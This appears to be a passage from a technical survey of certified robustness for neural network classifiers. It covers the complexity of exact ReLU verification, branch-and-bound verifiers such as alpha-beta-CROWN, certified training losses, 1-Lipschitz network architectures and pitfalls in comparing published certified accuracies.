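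Thirty unstable neurons have over a billion possible on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early complete verifier, contained the first proof that exact verification is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in that proof.

The first part of proving that verification is NP-complete is showing that a short piece of evidence can confirm that a counterexample exists. The original proof used the counterexample itself as evidence but didn't show that its coordinates could be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the neurons instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a matching counterexample, if one exists, in polynomial time. The same argument shows that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

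The second part is that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact construction based on Max-Cut. That problem asks how to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Give each node an input between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

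$$\sum_{\text{edges } ij} \text{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \text{ReLU}(x_j - x_i) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} |x_i - x_j|.$$

The sum is convex in each input, so some maximum has every input at 0 or 1. The output then counts the edges between the vertices set to 0 and those set to 1. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below k would solve Max-Cut, which is NP-complete. The network has a single hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

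These constructions use carefully chosen weights, so slightly irregular weights might make the problem easy. Soltanalian proved that even after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight, no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks and doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

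Verifying a network by enumerating its linear regions is faster when the network has few inputs, but the running time still grows with an exponent of (ℓ − 1)d for ℓ layers and d inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that such methods are essentially optimal under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

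A counterexample to robustness is quick to check, but there is not always a comparably short proof of robustness. The verifier may have to work through every case, and it often runs out of time. Certified accuracy counts these timeouts as failures.

The reported figure therefore depends on the time limit, hardware and verifier as well as the network. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. An older branch-and-bound method based on linear programming timed out on 36%, 49% and 39% of the properties, while the best version of β-CROWN timed out on 3%, 2% and 0%. On one network that Gowal and colleagues tested, however, timeouts affected certified accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points, because at most 58 of 10,000 MNIST images timed out at any of three radii.

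### How α,β-CROWN combines the steps

α,β-CROWN first tries to break the property with projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier. This saves a lot of work when the network is fragile. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the attack settled every case with a counterexample on four image benchmarks, so the later stages had only proofs to look for. If the attack fails, the verifier computes linear bounds with optimized slopes. Many properties need nothing more.

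Verifiers use branch and bound for cases that the initial bounds leave undecided. For images, the verifier usually splits neurons. One common way to choose a split is to estimate how much each would improve the bound, test the most promising few with a quick bound computation, and keep the best. For networks with only a few inputs, such as vehicle controllers, the verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes, which reduces the relaxation error. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes processing tens of thousands of boxes at once.

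A graphics processor suits this search because all the subproblems use the same weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes, multipliers and fixed neurons. The verifier can stack thousands of them and bound them all with the same large matrix multiplications, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. It then discards the subproblems it has proved, splits the others and repeats.

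Ladner and colleagues list several additions in the tool's current version. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that link several neurons and tighten the bounds. For small networks, the tool can pass tight neuron ranges to a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose optimizer for problems with yes-or-no variables. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that Clip-and-Verify cut both problem size and running time by over half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

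How much branching helps depends on the network. Wang and colleagues measured the share of 1,000 images that each method could certify under L-infinity changes:

| Network | CROWN alone | With branch and bound | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 fully connected | 16.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
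| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

For the residual network, the bounds from the proofs and the attacks are equal, so 24.8% is exact. The small fully connected network still has a gap of 14 points between the two bounds, which shows that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify.

### Training networks that are easy to certify

On an ordinary network, bounds that are quick to compute are usually too wide to prove anything. Positive and negative contributions to a neuron mostly cancel in practice, but the interval rule adds their absolute sizes. In a new network with 512 neurons per layer and the usual random starting weights, with variance 2/512, each layer widens the average interval about thirteenfold, so three layers widen it about 2,000 times. Wide intervals also make more neurons unstable, which loosens linear bounds and multiplies the cases that branch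 and bound must consider.

Adversarial training doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues tested one adversarially trained MNIST network on which attacks failed for 76.5% of images. CROWN certified only 1.0% of the images, while branch and bound certified 70.5%.

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. Let $\underline{m}_i$ be a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's margin over class i, for all inputs in the ball. The verified loss is the usual cross-entropy computed on these worst-case margins:

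$$L_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

Replacing the bounds with the margins on the clean image gives the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$, and replacing them with the margins on an adversarial example gives $L_{\text{adv}}$. The true worst-case loss, which training would ideally minimize, is at least $L_{\text{adv}}$ and at most $L_{\text{ver}}$.

**IBP** computes the margins with intervals and minimizes

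$$\kappa L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{ver}}.$$

Gowal and colleagues lower κ from 1 to 1/2 while raising the radius from zero to its target. Training works worse without the gradual increase in radius. By the end of training, the intervals are much tighter. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, intervals alone certified half a percentage point fewer of the images than a complete solver did. At 2/255, the difference was 5.9 points.

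**CROWN-IBP** aims for tighter bounds early in training, when intervals are at their worst. It uses intervals for the hidden neurons and runs CROWN's backward pass only for the output, which avoids most of CROWN's cost. The loss has the same form as for IBP, with the margins

$$\underline{m}_i = \beta\,\underline{m}_i^{\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_i^{\text{IBP}}.$$

This β is a mixing weight, unrelated to β-CROWN's multipliers, and training usually lowers it from 1 to 0.

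**SABR** propagates intervals from only a small part of the ball. An attack finds a damaging point x′, and the method bounds the margins over a box of radius τε around it, with τ below 1:

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{ver}}(x', \tau\varepsilon).$$

The attack keeps x′ far enough from the edge of the original ball that the small box fits inside. Smaller boxes produce much narrower intervals, so training favors tight bounds over accuracy less strongly.

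**MTL-IBP** mixes the two losses directly:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha L_{\text{ver}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Setting α to 1 gives pure interval training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. (The letter again has nothing to do with CROWN's slopes.)

A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss doesn't prove that a network is robust, because neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Certification comes after training, usually from a complete verifier. Both methods accept somewhat looser interval bounds in return for higher clean accuracy, and rely on branch and bound to certify inputs that interval bounds can't.

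The tuning parameters control a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, which makes comparisons from a single setting unreliable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best combinations of the two for each method. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent methods had improved on older ones less than published results suggested, especially at large radii. SABR was generally better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. All the leading methods still relied on interval bounds, although linear bounds are tighter on a fixed network. A bound's tightness before training evidently matters less than how well the network can adapt to it.

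### Why L2 balls are harder

Bound propagation works best for L-infinity balls, where each input can vary independently of the others. In an L2 ball, how far one input can move depends on how far the others have moved. CROWN accounts for this dependence at the last step, when it minimizes a linear function over the ball, but it chooses the lines for individual neurons as if the inputs filled a surrounding box. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

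*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with two ReLUs on the unit disc. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the usual lines give an upper bound of $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$. Its maximum on the disc is about 1.71, while the true maximum is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The same slopes with a smaller constant, $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1/\sqrt{2}$, also give a valid upper bound on the disc, and its maximum there is exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

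SDP-CROWN makes this correction throughout the network. It derives the new constant from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that can represent how neurons vary together. Solving such a program directly requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons, and the time grows with the cube of their number. Chiu and colleagues reduced the part they needed to a formula with one extra parameter per layer, which gradient ascent can tune along with CROWN's slopes. For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, the constant in a lower bound with slopes g changes from

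$$-\rho\,\|\min(g, 0)\|_1 \quad\text{to}\quad -\rho\,\|\min(g, 0)\|_2.$$

The second is smaller by a factor of up to √n, and no better constant exists for those slopes. For deeper networks and other centres, the evidence for an improvement is experimental.

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks, each on 200 images. They had retrained all nine to have small Lipschitz constants, because otherwise there would have been little L2 robustness to certify. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The branch-and-bound column shows the best result from β-CROWN and two versions with cutting planes. The Lipschitz column shows the better result from two estimates, one of which multiplies the layers' individual constants.

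| Network | L2 radius | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 41 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0 | 19.5 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
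| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 | 36 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 6 | 18 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

On the eight convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN beat branch and bound by 6.5 to 79.5 points. It beat the Lipschitz estimates by 2 to 3 points on MNIST and 4 to 16.5 on CIFAR-10. On the largest network, which has 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN averaged 73 seconds per image, while multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants took 1.2 seconds in total. On the small fully connected network, branch and bound did better than SDP-CROWN, and a full semidefinite program certified 53% of images, almost all of those that survived the attacks, but took about 20 minutes per image.

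The retraining favours Lipschitz estimates, so SDP-CROWN's lead over them is more impressive than it looks. However, the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on networks trained without that restriction. The CIFAR-10 radii are also small. A radius of 24/255 is about 0.09, whereas the smoothing results in the previous section start at 0.25.

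## Building a network with a known Lipschitz constant

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a fast upper bound on the whole network's constant, but in Chiu and colleagues' tests this method certified fewer images than SDP-CROWN did. Lipschitz networks are built so that this bound is tight.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose F returns one score per class and has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm. Changing the input by δ moves the vector of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the predicted class y and a rival j is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap can shrink by at most √2 L‖δ‖. If M is the margin over the closest rival, the prediction can't change within

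$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.6/1.414, or about 0.424. Papers on these networks usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.4235), which need margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the rival's rises by the same amount. If the last layer is linear, with weight vectors $w_y$ and $w_j$ for the two classes, and everything before it is 1-Lipschitz, the gap between their scores changes by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|$ per unit of distance, which can be smaller than √2. *LipNeXt* uses this bound to compute a separate radius for each rival class and takes the smallest.

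For L-infinity changes, the margin is divided by 2L, because each score can move by the full L‖δ‖. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a condition that is four times too weak, requiring only that the margin exceed Lε/2. For example, if the two scores are x and −x, then L is 1. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6, so the paper's condition would certify changes of up to 1.2, but a change of 0.3 already produces a tie.

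A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gave a certified radius of 0.24.

### Why layers should preserve distances

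When one function follows another, the Lipschitz constant of their composition is at most the product of their constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid L for a network of these layers. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard for general networks.

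For an ordinary network, the product is too large to be useful. With 512 neurons per layer and the usual random starting weights, each layer's spectral norm is about 2.83, so the product over 20 layers is about a billion. A margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000000007. The bound is loose because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their norms is 9.

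Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm reduces the product of the norms to 1 but makes the margins tiny. In the random network above, each rescaled layer would halve the length of a typical vector, even before the ReLU. Twenty layers would shrink the differences between inputs by a factor of about a million.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, which means that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, the product of their norms is exactly 1, and the linear layers do not shrink any distances.

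Full-strength layers matter because the certificate is only as good as the network's slope. In a two-class network with a single score, the ideal score would be the distance to the decision boundary, which changes at a rate of exactly 1 almost everywhere. A score that changes more slowly underestimates that distance. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with weight norms of at most 1 has slope 1 almost everywhere, its matrices can all have singular values of 1 without changing the function. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions.)

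### Holding each layer at one

One approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks (2017) use

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty, with the right step size, matches an orthogonalization algorithm from 1971. Each step replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Training can afford only a few such steps after each weight update, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away again. The matrices end up only roughly orthogonal, so the certificate has to divide by an upper bound on the norms that training actually reached. An estimate that is too low would make it false.

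Other methods penalize an estimate of the network's overall Lipschitz constant without constraining individual singular values. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) found that this kind of penalty worked best for convolutions, while dense layers, which connect every input to every output, benefited from exact orthogonality.

Reparameterization makes the constraint automatic. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and a fixed formula turns V into a 1-Lipschitz layer. These are the main formulas for dense layers, with $A = V - V^\top$:

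| Method | Layer |
|---|---|
| Cayley | $W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$ |
| SOC | $W = I + A + A^2/2 + A^3/6 + \dots$ |
| Cholesky | $W = V C^{-\top}$, where $C$ is lower triangular and $V^\top V = CC^\top$ |
| BRO | $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ |
| AOL | $W = V D^{-1/2}$, with $D$ a diagonal matrix computed from $V^\top V$ |
| CPL | $x - \frac{2}{\lVert V\rVert_2^2}\,V^\top\,\text{ReLU}(Vx + b)$ |
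| SLL | $x - 2V D^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(V^\top x + b)$ |

Cayley, SOC, Cholesky and BRO all produce orthogonal matrices. BRO, from Lai and colleagues, is the easiest to picture. It computes W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ from a matrix V. If V has a single column, W reflects space across the hyperplane perpendicular to that column. With n columns, W reverses n directions and leaves the rest unchanged. V has to be narrower than W because a square V always gives W = −I, and a narrow V also keeps the matrix inverse small. Every W of this form is symmetric, so a single BRO layer can't rotate two-dimensional space by 90 degrees, though several in a row can, because two reflections make a rotation. Lai and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in practice.

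Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency if the image wraps around at its edges. The layer makes each of those matrices orthogonal, multiplies, and transforms the result back. BRO does the same but uses a different formula to make the matrices orthogonal. SOC works on the kernel directly, but it has to cut off an infinite series, which can leave the layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1.

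The choice among these layers seems to have little effect on certified accuracy. When Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of convolution in the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 varied only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Some kinds needed so much memory that their networks had to have fewer layers, which may account for part of the difference. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) provides ready-made versions of many of these layers.

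AOL only guarantees a norm of at most 1. Each diagonal entry of D is the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of $V^\top V$, and the formula divides each column of V by the square root of that sum. If the columns of V are already at right angles to each other, the rescaled columns have length 1 and the layer preserves distances. Otherwise the layer shrinks some vectors.

CPL and SLL are residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. In an ordinary residual layer, x + G(x), the constant can reach 2 even if G is 1-Lipschitz, so 20 layers could magnify distances a million times. CPL avoids this by choosing the correction carefully. For two inputs that differ by Δ, the ReLU multiplies each coordinate of VΔ by some factor between 0 and 1. With those factors in a diagonal matrix S, the outputs differ by

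$$\left(I - \frac{2}{\|V\|_2^2}\,V^\top S V\right)\Delta.$$

The eigenvalues of $V^\top S V$ lie between 0 and $\|V\|_2^2$, so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1. Two outputs are therefore never further apart than their inputs. SLL replaces the spectral norm, which takes an iterative calculation, with AOL's row sums.

Holding every layer's Lipschitz constant at one is sufficient but not necessary, since a layer that stretches distances can follow one that shrinks them. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) derive joint constraints for all the layers inside a residual block. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 UCI datasets, which are tables of measurements rather than images.

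### Activations that keep the gradient

ReLU never stretches a distance, but it can erase one, because it turns every negative number into zero. The absolute value function shows what this costs. A network can compute it as

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has weights (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaling both layers to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin.

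Anil and colleagues proved that if a plain feed-forward network has weight matrices of norm at most 1, an activation that acts on each neuron separately and never decreases, and slope 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear. A ReLU network can therefore keep its full slope only by never using the bend in the ReLU. When they trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant limited to 10, the networks reached only about 8, and in the worst case about 10% of the neurons were active on every input and so acted linearly.

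Their alternative is to sort the neurons' values. MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. This only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. A network using MaxMin can also compute the absolute value exactly with weight vectors of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer takes the dot product with (1, −1)/√2, which gives |x|. GroupSort, the general version, sorts larger groups.

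The advantage is large on functions that need full slope everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks to fit cone-shaped functions, using an objective with a best possible value of 1:

| Activation | 128 inputs | 512 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A seven-layer network with 128 inputs reached 0.60 with ReLU and 0.95 with MaxMin. Sorting the whole layer did best here, but the researchers often found it harder to train than MaxMin.

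*LipNeXt* uses absolute values. Its activation, β-Abs, replaces a fraction β of the neurons with their absolute values and leaves the others unchanged. At β = 0.5 it is equivalent to MaxMin with a 45-degree rotation before and after, because

$$\max(a, b) = \frac{(a + b) + |a - b|}{2}.$$

β controls how non-linear the layer is. The default is 0.75, though clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 84.3% and 85.0% for every activation tested.

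### How LipNeXt is built

Reparameterized layers recompute W from V throughout training. LipNeXt has no V. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update moves them to another orthogonal matrix. If X is the current matrix and G is the gradient of the loss, a plain gradient step, up to a constant in the learning rate η, is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(X^\top G - G^\top X), \qquad X \leftarrow X \exp(-\eta A).$$

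The first formula keeps only the part of the gradient that turns the matrix without stretching it. The exponential of the resulting A is always orthogonal, so the new X is too. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, or smooth curved surface, and this update moves along it, whereas a straight step would leave it.

SOC applies the same exponential to the whole parameter matrix, while LipNeXt applies it only to updates, and a few terms of the series are enough when these are small. If an update's norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the squared term, and the first omitted term is at most about 0.00002. It uses more terms for larger updates, and the full exponential for those with a norm of 1 or more. Small errors still add up, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

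The design has no attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, and no convolutions. Instead, some channels of the image shift by one pixel. A theorem in *LipNeXt* motivates this choice. If a convolution treats each channel separately and the image wraps around, it preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the image. (The printed proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for kernels as wide as the image. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances. The theorem does hold when the kernel spans at most half the image in each direction, as small kernels normally do.)

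One block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top\, \mathcal{S}(R(X + p)) + b\big),$$

where X now stands for the block's input, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, 𝒮 is the shift and σ is β-Abs. The learned term p marks each pixel's position, which wrapping around would otherwise obscure. Without R, the same channels would move in every block. In the default setting, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of four directions. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this setting, 62.2% with no shift and 79.0% when every channel moved. After the last block, the network takes the L2 norm of each channel over all pixels, which is also a 1-Lipschitz operation, and passes the results to the final classifier. The largest version has two billion parameters.

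### Losses that buy margin

A 1-Lipschitz network has valid certificates before any training, but its margins must grow before those certificates are useful. The network can't scale up its scores to reduce cross-entropy, the usual loss. Even when the correct class leads each of its nine rivals by 0.6, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives it only 17%. The loss therefore continues to reward larger margins on images that the network already classifies comfortably.

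The hinge loss stops at a target. For a chosen radius ε it is

$$\max\left(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - M\right),$$

where M is the correct class's margin, so it is zero once the network certifies the image at ε. A smoother alternative subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature before applying cross-entropy. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures help at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

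GloRo turns certification into classification by adding an extra class that means "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. Suppose a network with L = 1 gives scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. At a radius of ε = 108/255, the extra class scores 0.999, just below the top score, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 1.107, so the prediction is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, rewards correct predictions that score above the extra class.

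GloRo's extra score depends only on the closest rival class, and a different class may become the closest after the next update. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced the EMMA loss, which adjusts the scores of all rival classes before computing cross-entropy, so it trains against attacks towards every class at once. LipNeXt uses this loss.

Lai and colleagues start from the idea that a Lipschitz network has a limited supply of margin to distribute. Their logit annealing loss is

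$$-T\,(1 - p_t)^{\beta}\,\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the correct class's probability after the offset and temperature adjustments, and T is the temperature. The middle factor fades out images with comfortable margins. At β = 2, for example, it is 0.25 when $p_t$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.9. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, 0.258 with cross-entropy, and 0.275 with an earlier loss that rewards every increase in margin equally. The earlier loss also spread the radii more widely.

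Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. It bounds the network's capacity by a quantity proportional to the average length of the inputs, which is roughly 30 for CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1. At margins below 1, the resulting lower bound on the loss is negative and therefore uninformative.

### What the constraint costs

A network with a limit on L can still represent any decision boundary that an ordinary feed-forward network can, because dividing all of the ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. But this also divides the margins by that constant, so the certified radii may be too small to be useful. It is difficult to combine a complicated boundary with large margins when each layer must obey the constraint. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reports that existing Lipschitz networks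 had trouble fitting even small training sets, and adds dense layers to increase their capacity.

Universality theorems address whether the layers themselves limit what the network can represent. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a bounded region. Their proof requires the family of functions these networks compute to have two properties. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, which sorting provides. For any two points, it must also contain a function that takes any two chosen values there, provided that the values differ by no more than the distance between the points.

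The theorem covers L2 distances, but it limits the largest row sum of absolute values in the later weight matrices, whereas practical L2 networks limit the spectral norm. The proof doesn't carry over to the spectral norm because it combines two networks by stacking their matrices, and stacking two matrices with spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix with norm √2. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open, though they found no function that such networks failed to fit. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also uses L2 distances and a mixed norm on the weights.

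ReLU is adequate in residual layers. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that networks of CPL layers, which use ReLU, can also approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. With the single weight row (−1, 1)/√2 and no bias, a CPL layer maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to their maximum and minimum, so it is exactly MaxMin. However, the theorem places no explicit limit on the first linear map, while published networks hold its norm at 1. Their second theorem covers a design in which every part has an explicit limit. A width three more than the number of inputs is then enough, but the depth may have to grow without bound.

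Neither theorem shows how efficiently a network of practical size can approximate a function. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that limiting the product of layer norms restricts a network more than limiting its Lipschitz constant directly. In one earlier analysis with a fixed limit on the norms, the upper bound on the approximation error did not fall as the network grew.

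The theorems also concern single outputs, whereas a classifier has one score per class. Murari and colleagues can approximate functions with several outputs, but the approximating networks may exceed the Lipschitz limit. For certification, using a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class would avoid this problem. Each class's score could be the distance to the edge of its region, positive inside and negative outside. At a distance d from the nearest boundary, the top score is d and the next highest is −d, so the margin is 2d. The margin between two 1-Lipschitz scores shrinks by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is d, the largest possible. Networks that approximate these scores closely enough would therefore give almost the same radius, but the theorems do not show that training would find them.

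## How to compare certified accuracies measured in different ways

Two certified accuracies are directly comparable only if they use the same threat model and the same test, and published figures rarely do. According to *LipNeXt*, papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at an L2 radius of 36/255, while papers on smoothing usually use a radius of 1. Papers also differ in how many images they test, how large a network they use and how long they let a verifier run.

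### A checklist

| What to check | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Norm, radius and pixel scale | Equating an L2 radius with an L-infinity radius, or a radius on a −1-to-1 scale with one on a 0-to-1 scale |
| Test images and classes | Taking a chance difference for progress, or comparing tasks of unequal difficulty |
| Whether one classifier produced the whole row | Crediting a single network with the best result at every radius |
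| Clean accuracy | Overlooking a loss of accuracy on ordinary images |
| Pretraining and generated data | Crediting a method with gains that came from extra data |
| Size of the base classifier and any denoiser | Crediting a method with gains that came from a larger network |
| Failure probability and number of votes | Taking a limit on sampling for a lack of robustness |
| Verifier and time limit | Taking an unfinished proof for a lack of robustness |
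| Tuning of the older method | Beating a weak version of a competitor |

Confusing the L2 and L-infinity norms causes the largest errors. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image equally, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets each value change about 55 times as much as an L2 radius of 8/255 does. Dividing a certified L2 radius by the square root of the number of values gives a certified L-infinity radius.

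Many smoothing papers test 500 or 1,000 images because certifying each image takes many votes, while most deterministic papers use a full test set. At a certified accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points with 500 images, 3.0 with 1,000 and 1.0 with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Testing two methods on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. The number of classes also affects accuracy, so results from *LipNeXt*'s scaling experiments, which use 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, aren't directly comparable with results for the full set.

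A single row in a table of results can combine figures from several classifiers without indicating this. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) list Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results as 83%, 61%, 43%, 32% and 22% at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. In the original experiments, the 83% came from the classifier with σ = 0.12, the 61% from the one with σ = 0.25, and the last three figures from the one with σ = 0.5, which had a clean accuracy of only 66%.

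Clean accuracy can matter more than a small lead in certified accuracy. In a comparison by Carlini and colleagues, DRT, a method for training ensembles, certifies 30.4% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0, while their own system certifies 29.5%. But DRT's clean accuracy is 49.8%, about 10 points below their system's 60.0%.

Extra data helps most at small radii. Li and colleagues ran adversarial training for smoothing on CIFAR-10 with and without additional pretraining, using the same 110-layer architecture. Pretraining raised certified accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% at radius 0.25, but at radius 1.0 it was 37.2% with or without pretraining.

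The number of votes matters most near the sampling ceiling. To certify a radius of 3σ at a failure probability of 0.1%, a smoothed classifier can lose at most 3 votes out of 10,000, or about 100 out of 100,000, so it can have roughly three times the error rate with the larger sample. Raising the allowed failure probability from 0.1% to 5% has a smaller effect. With 100,000 votes, it would raise the ceiling from 3.81σ to 4.01σ.

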